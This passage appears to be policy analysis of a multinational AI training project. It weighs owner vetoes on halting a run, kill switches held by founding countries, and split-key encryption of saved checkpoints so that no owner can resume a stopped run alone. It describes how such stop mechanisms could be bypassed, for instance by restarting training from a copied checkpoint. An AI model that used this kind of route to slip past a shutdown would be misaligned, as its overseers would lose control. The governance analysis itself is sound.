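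Stopping training by default when an owner objects seems right for a system that might do irreversible harm, and a similar rule would have suited EDF at Taishan, where the reactor kept running while the owners discussed it. But any owner could also use the rule against the others, halting training to get better terms or to let its own lab at home catch up. The owner with the best rival lab would lose least from a long stoppage. The charter could limit each objection to three weeks and then refer the question to independent experts, but it would still need a rule for whether the computers stay off if the experts can't agree.

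A vote to stop a run must also take effect in practice, unlike the vote to dismiss Arm China's chief executive. In the Intelsat-style project, halting a run is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could presumably use its 52% to continue. But the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres, so any one of them could stop the run whatever the vote. Forethought suggests the switches mainly to prevent the United States from seizing the project, and doubts that the US government would accept them. A milder version in Forethought's draft treaty notes would let each founder destroy only its own chips, so the others could continue with the rest.

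Even a working switch would stop only the joint training run. Labs save copies of a model as they train it, and an owner with a recent copy and enough chips could resume training at home the next day. The owners could prevent this by encrypting the saved copies with a key that neither could use alone. In the lab Goldstein and Salib propose, encryption would protect only the model in training, because each country would already have every model the lab had finished.
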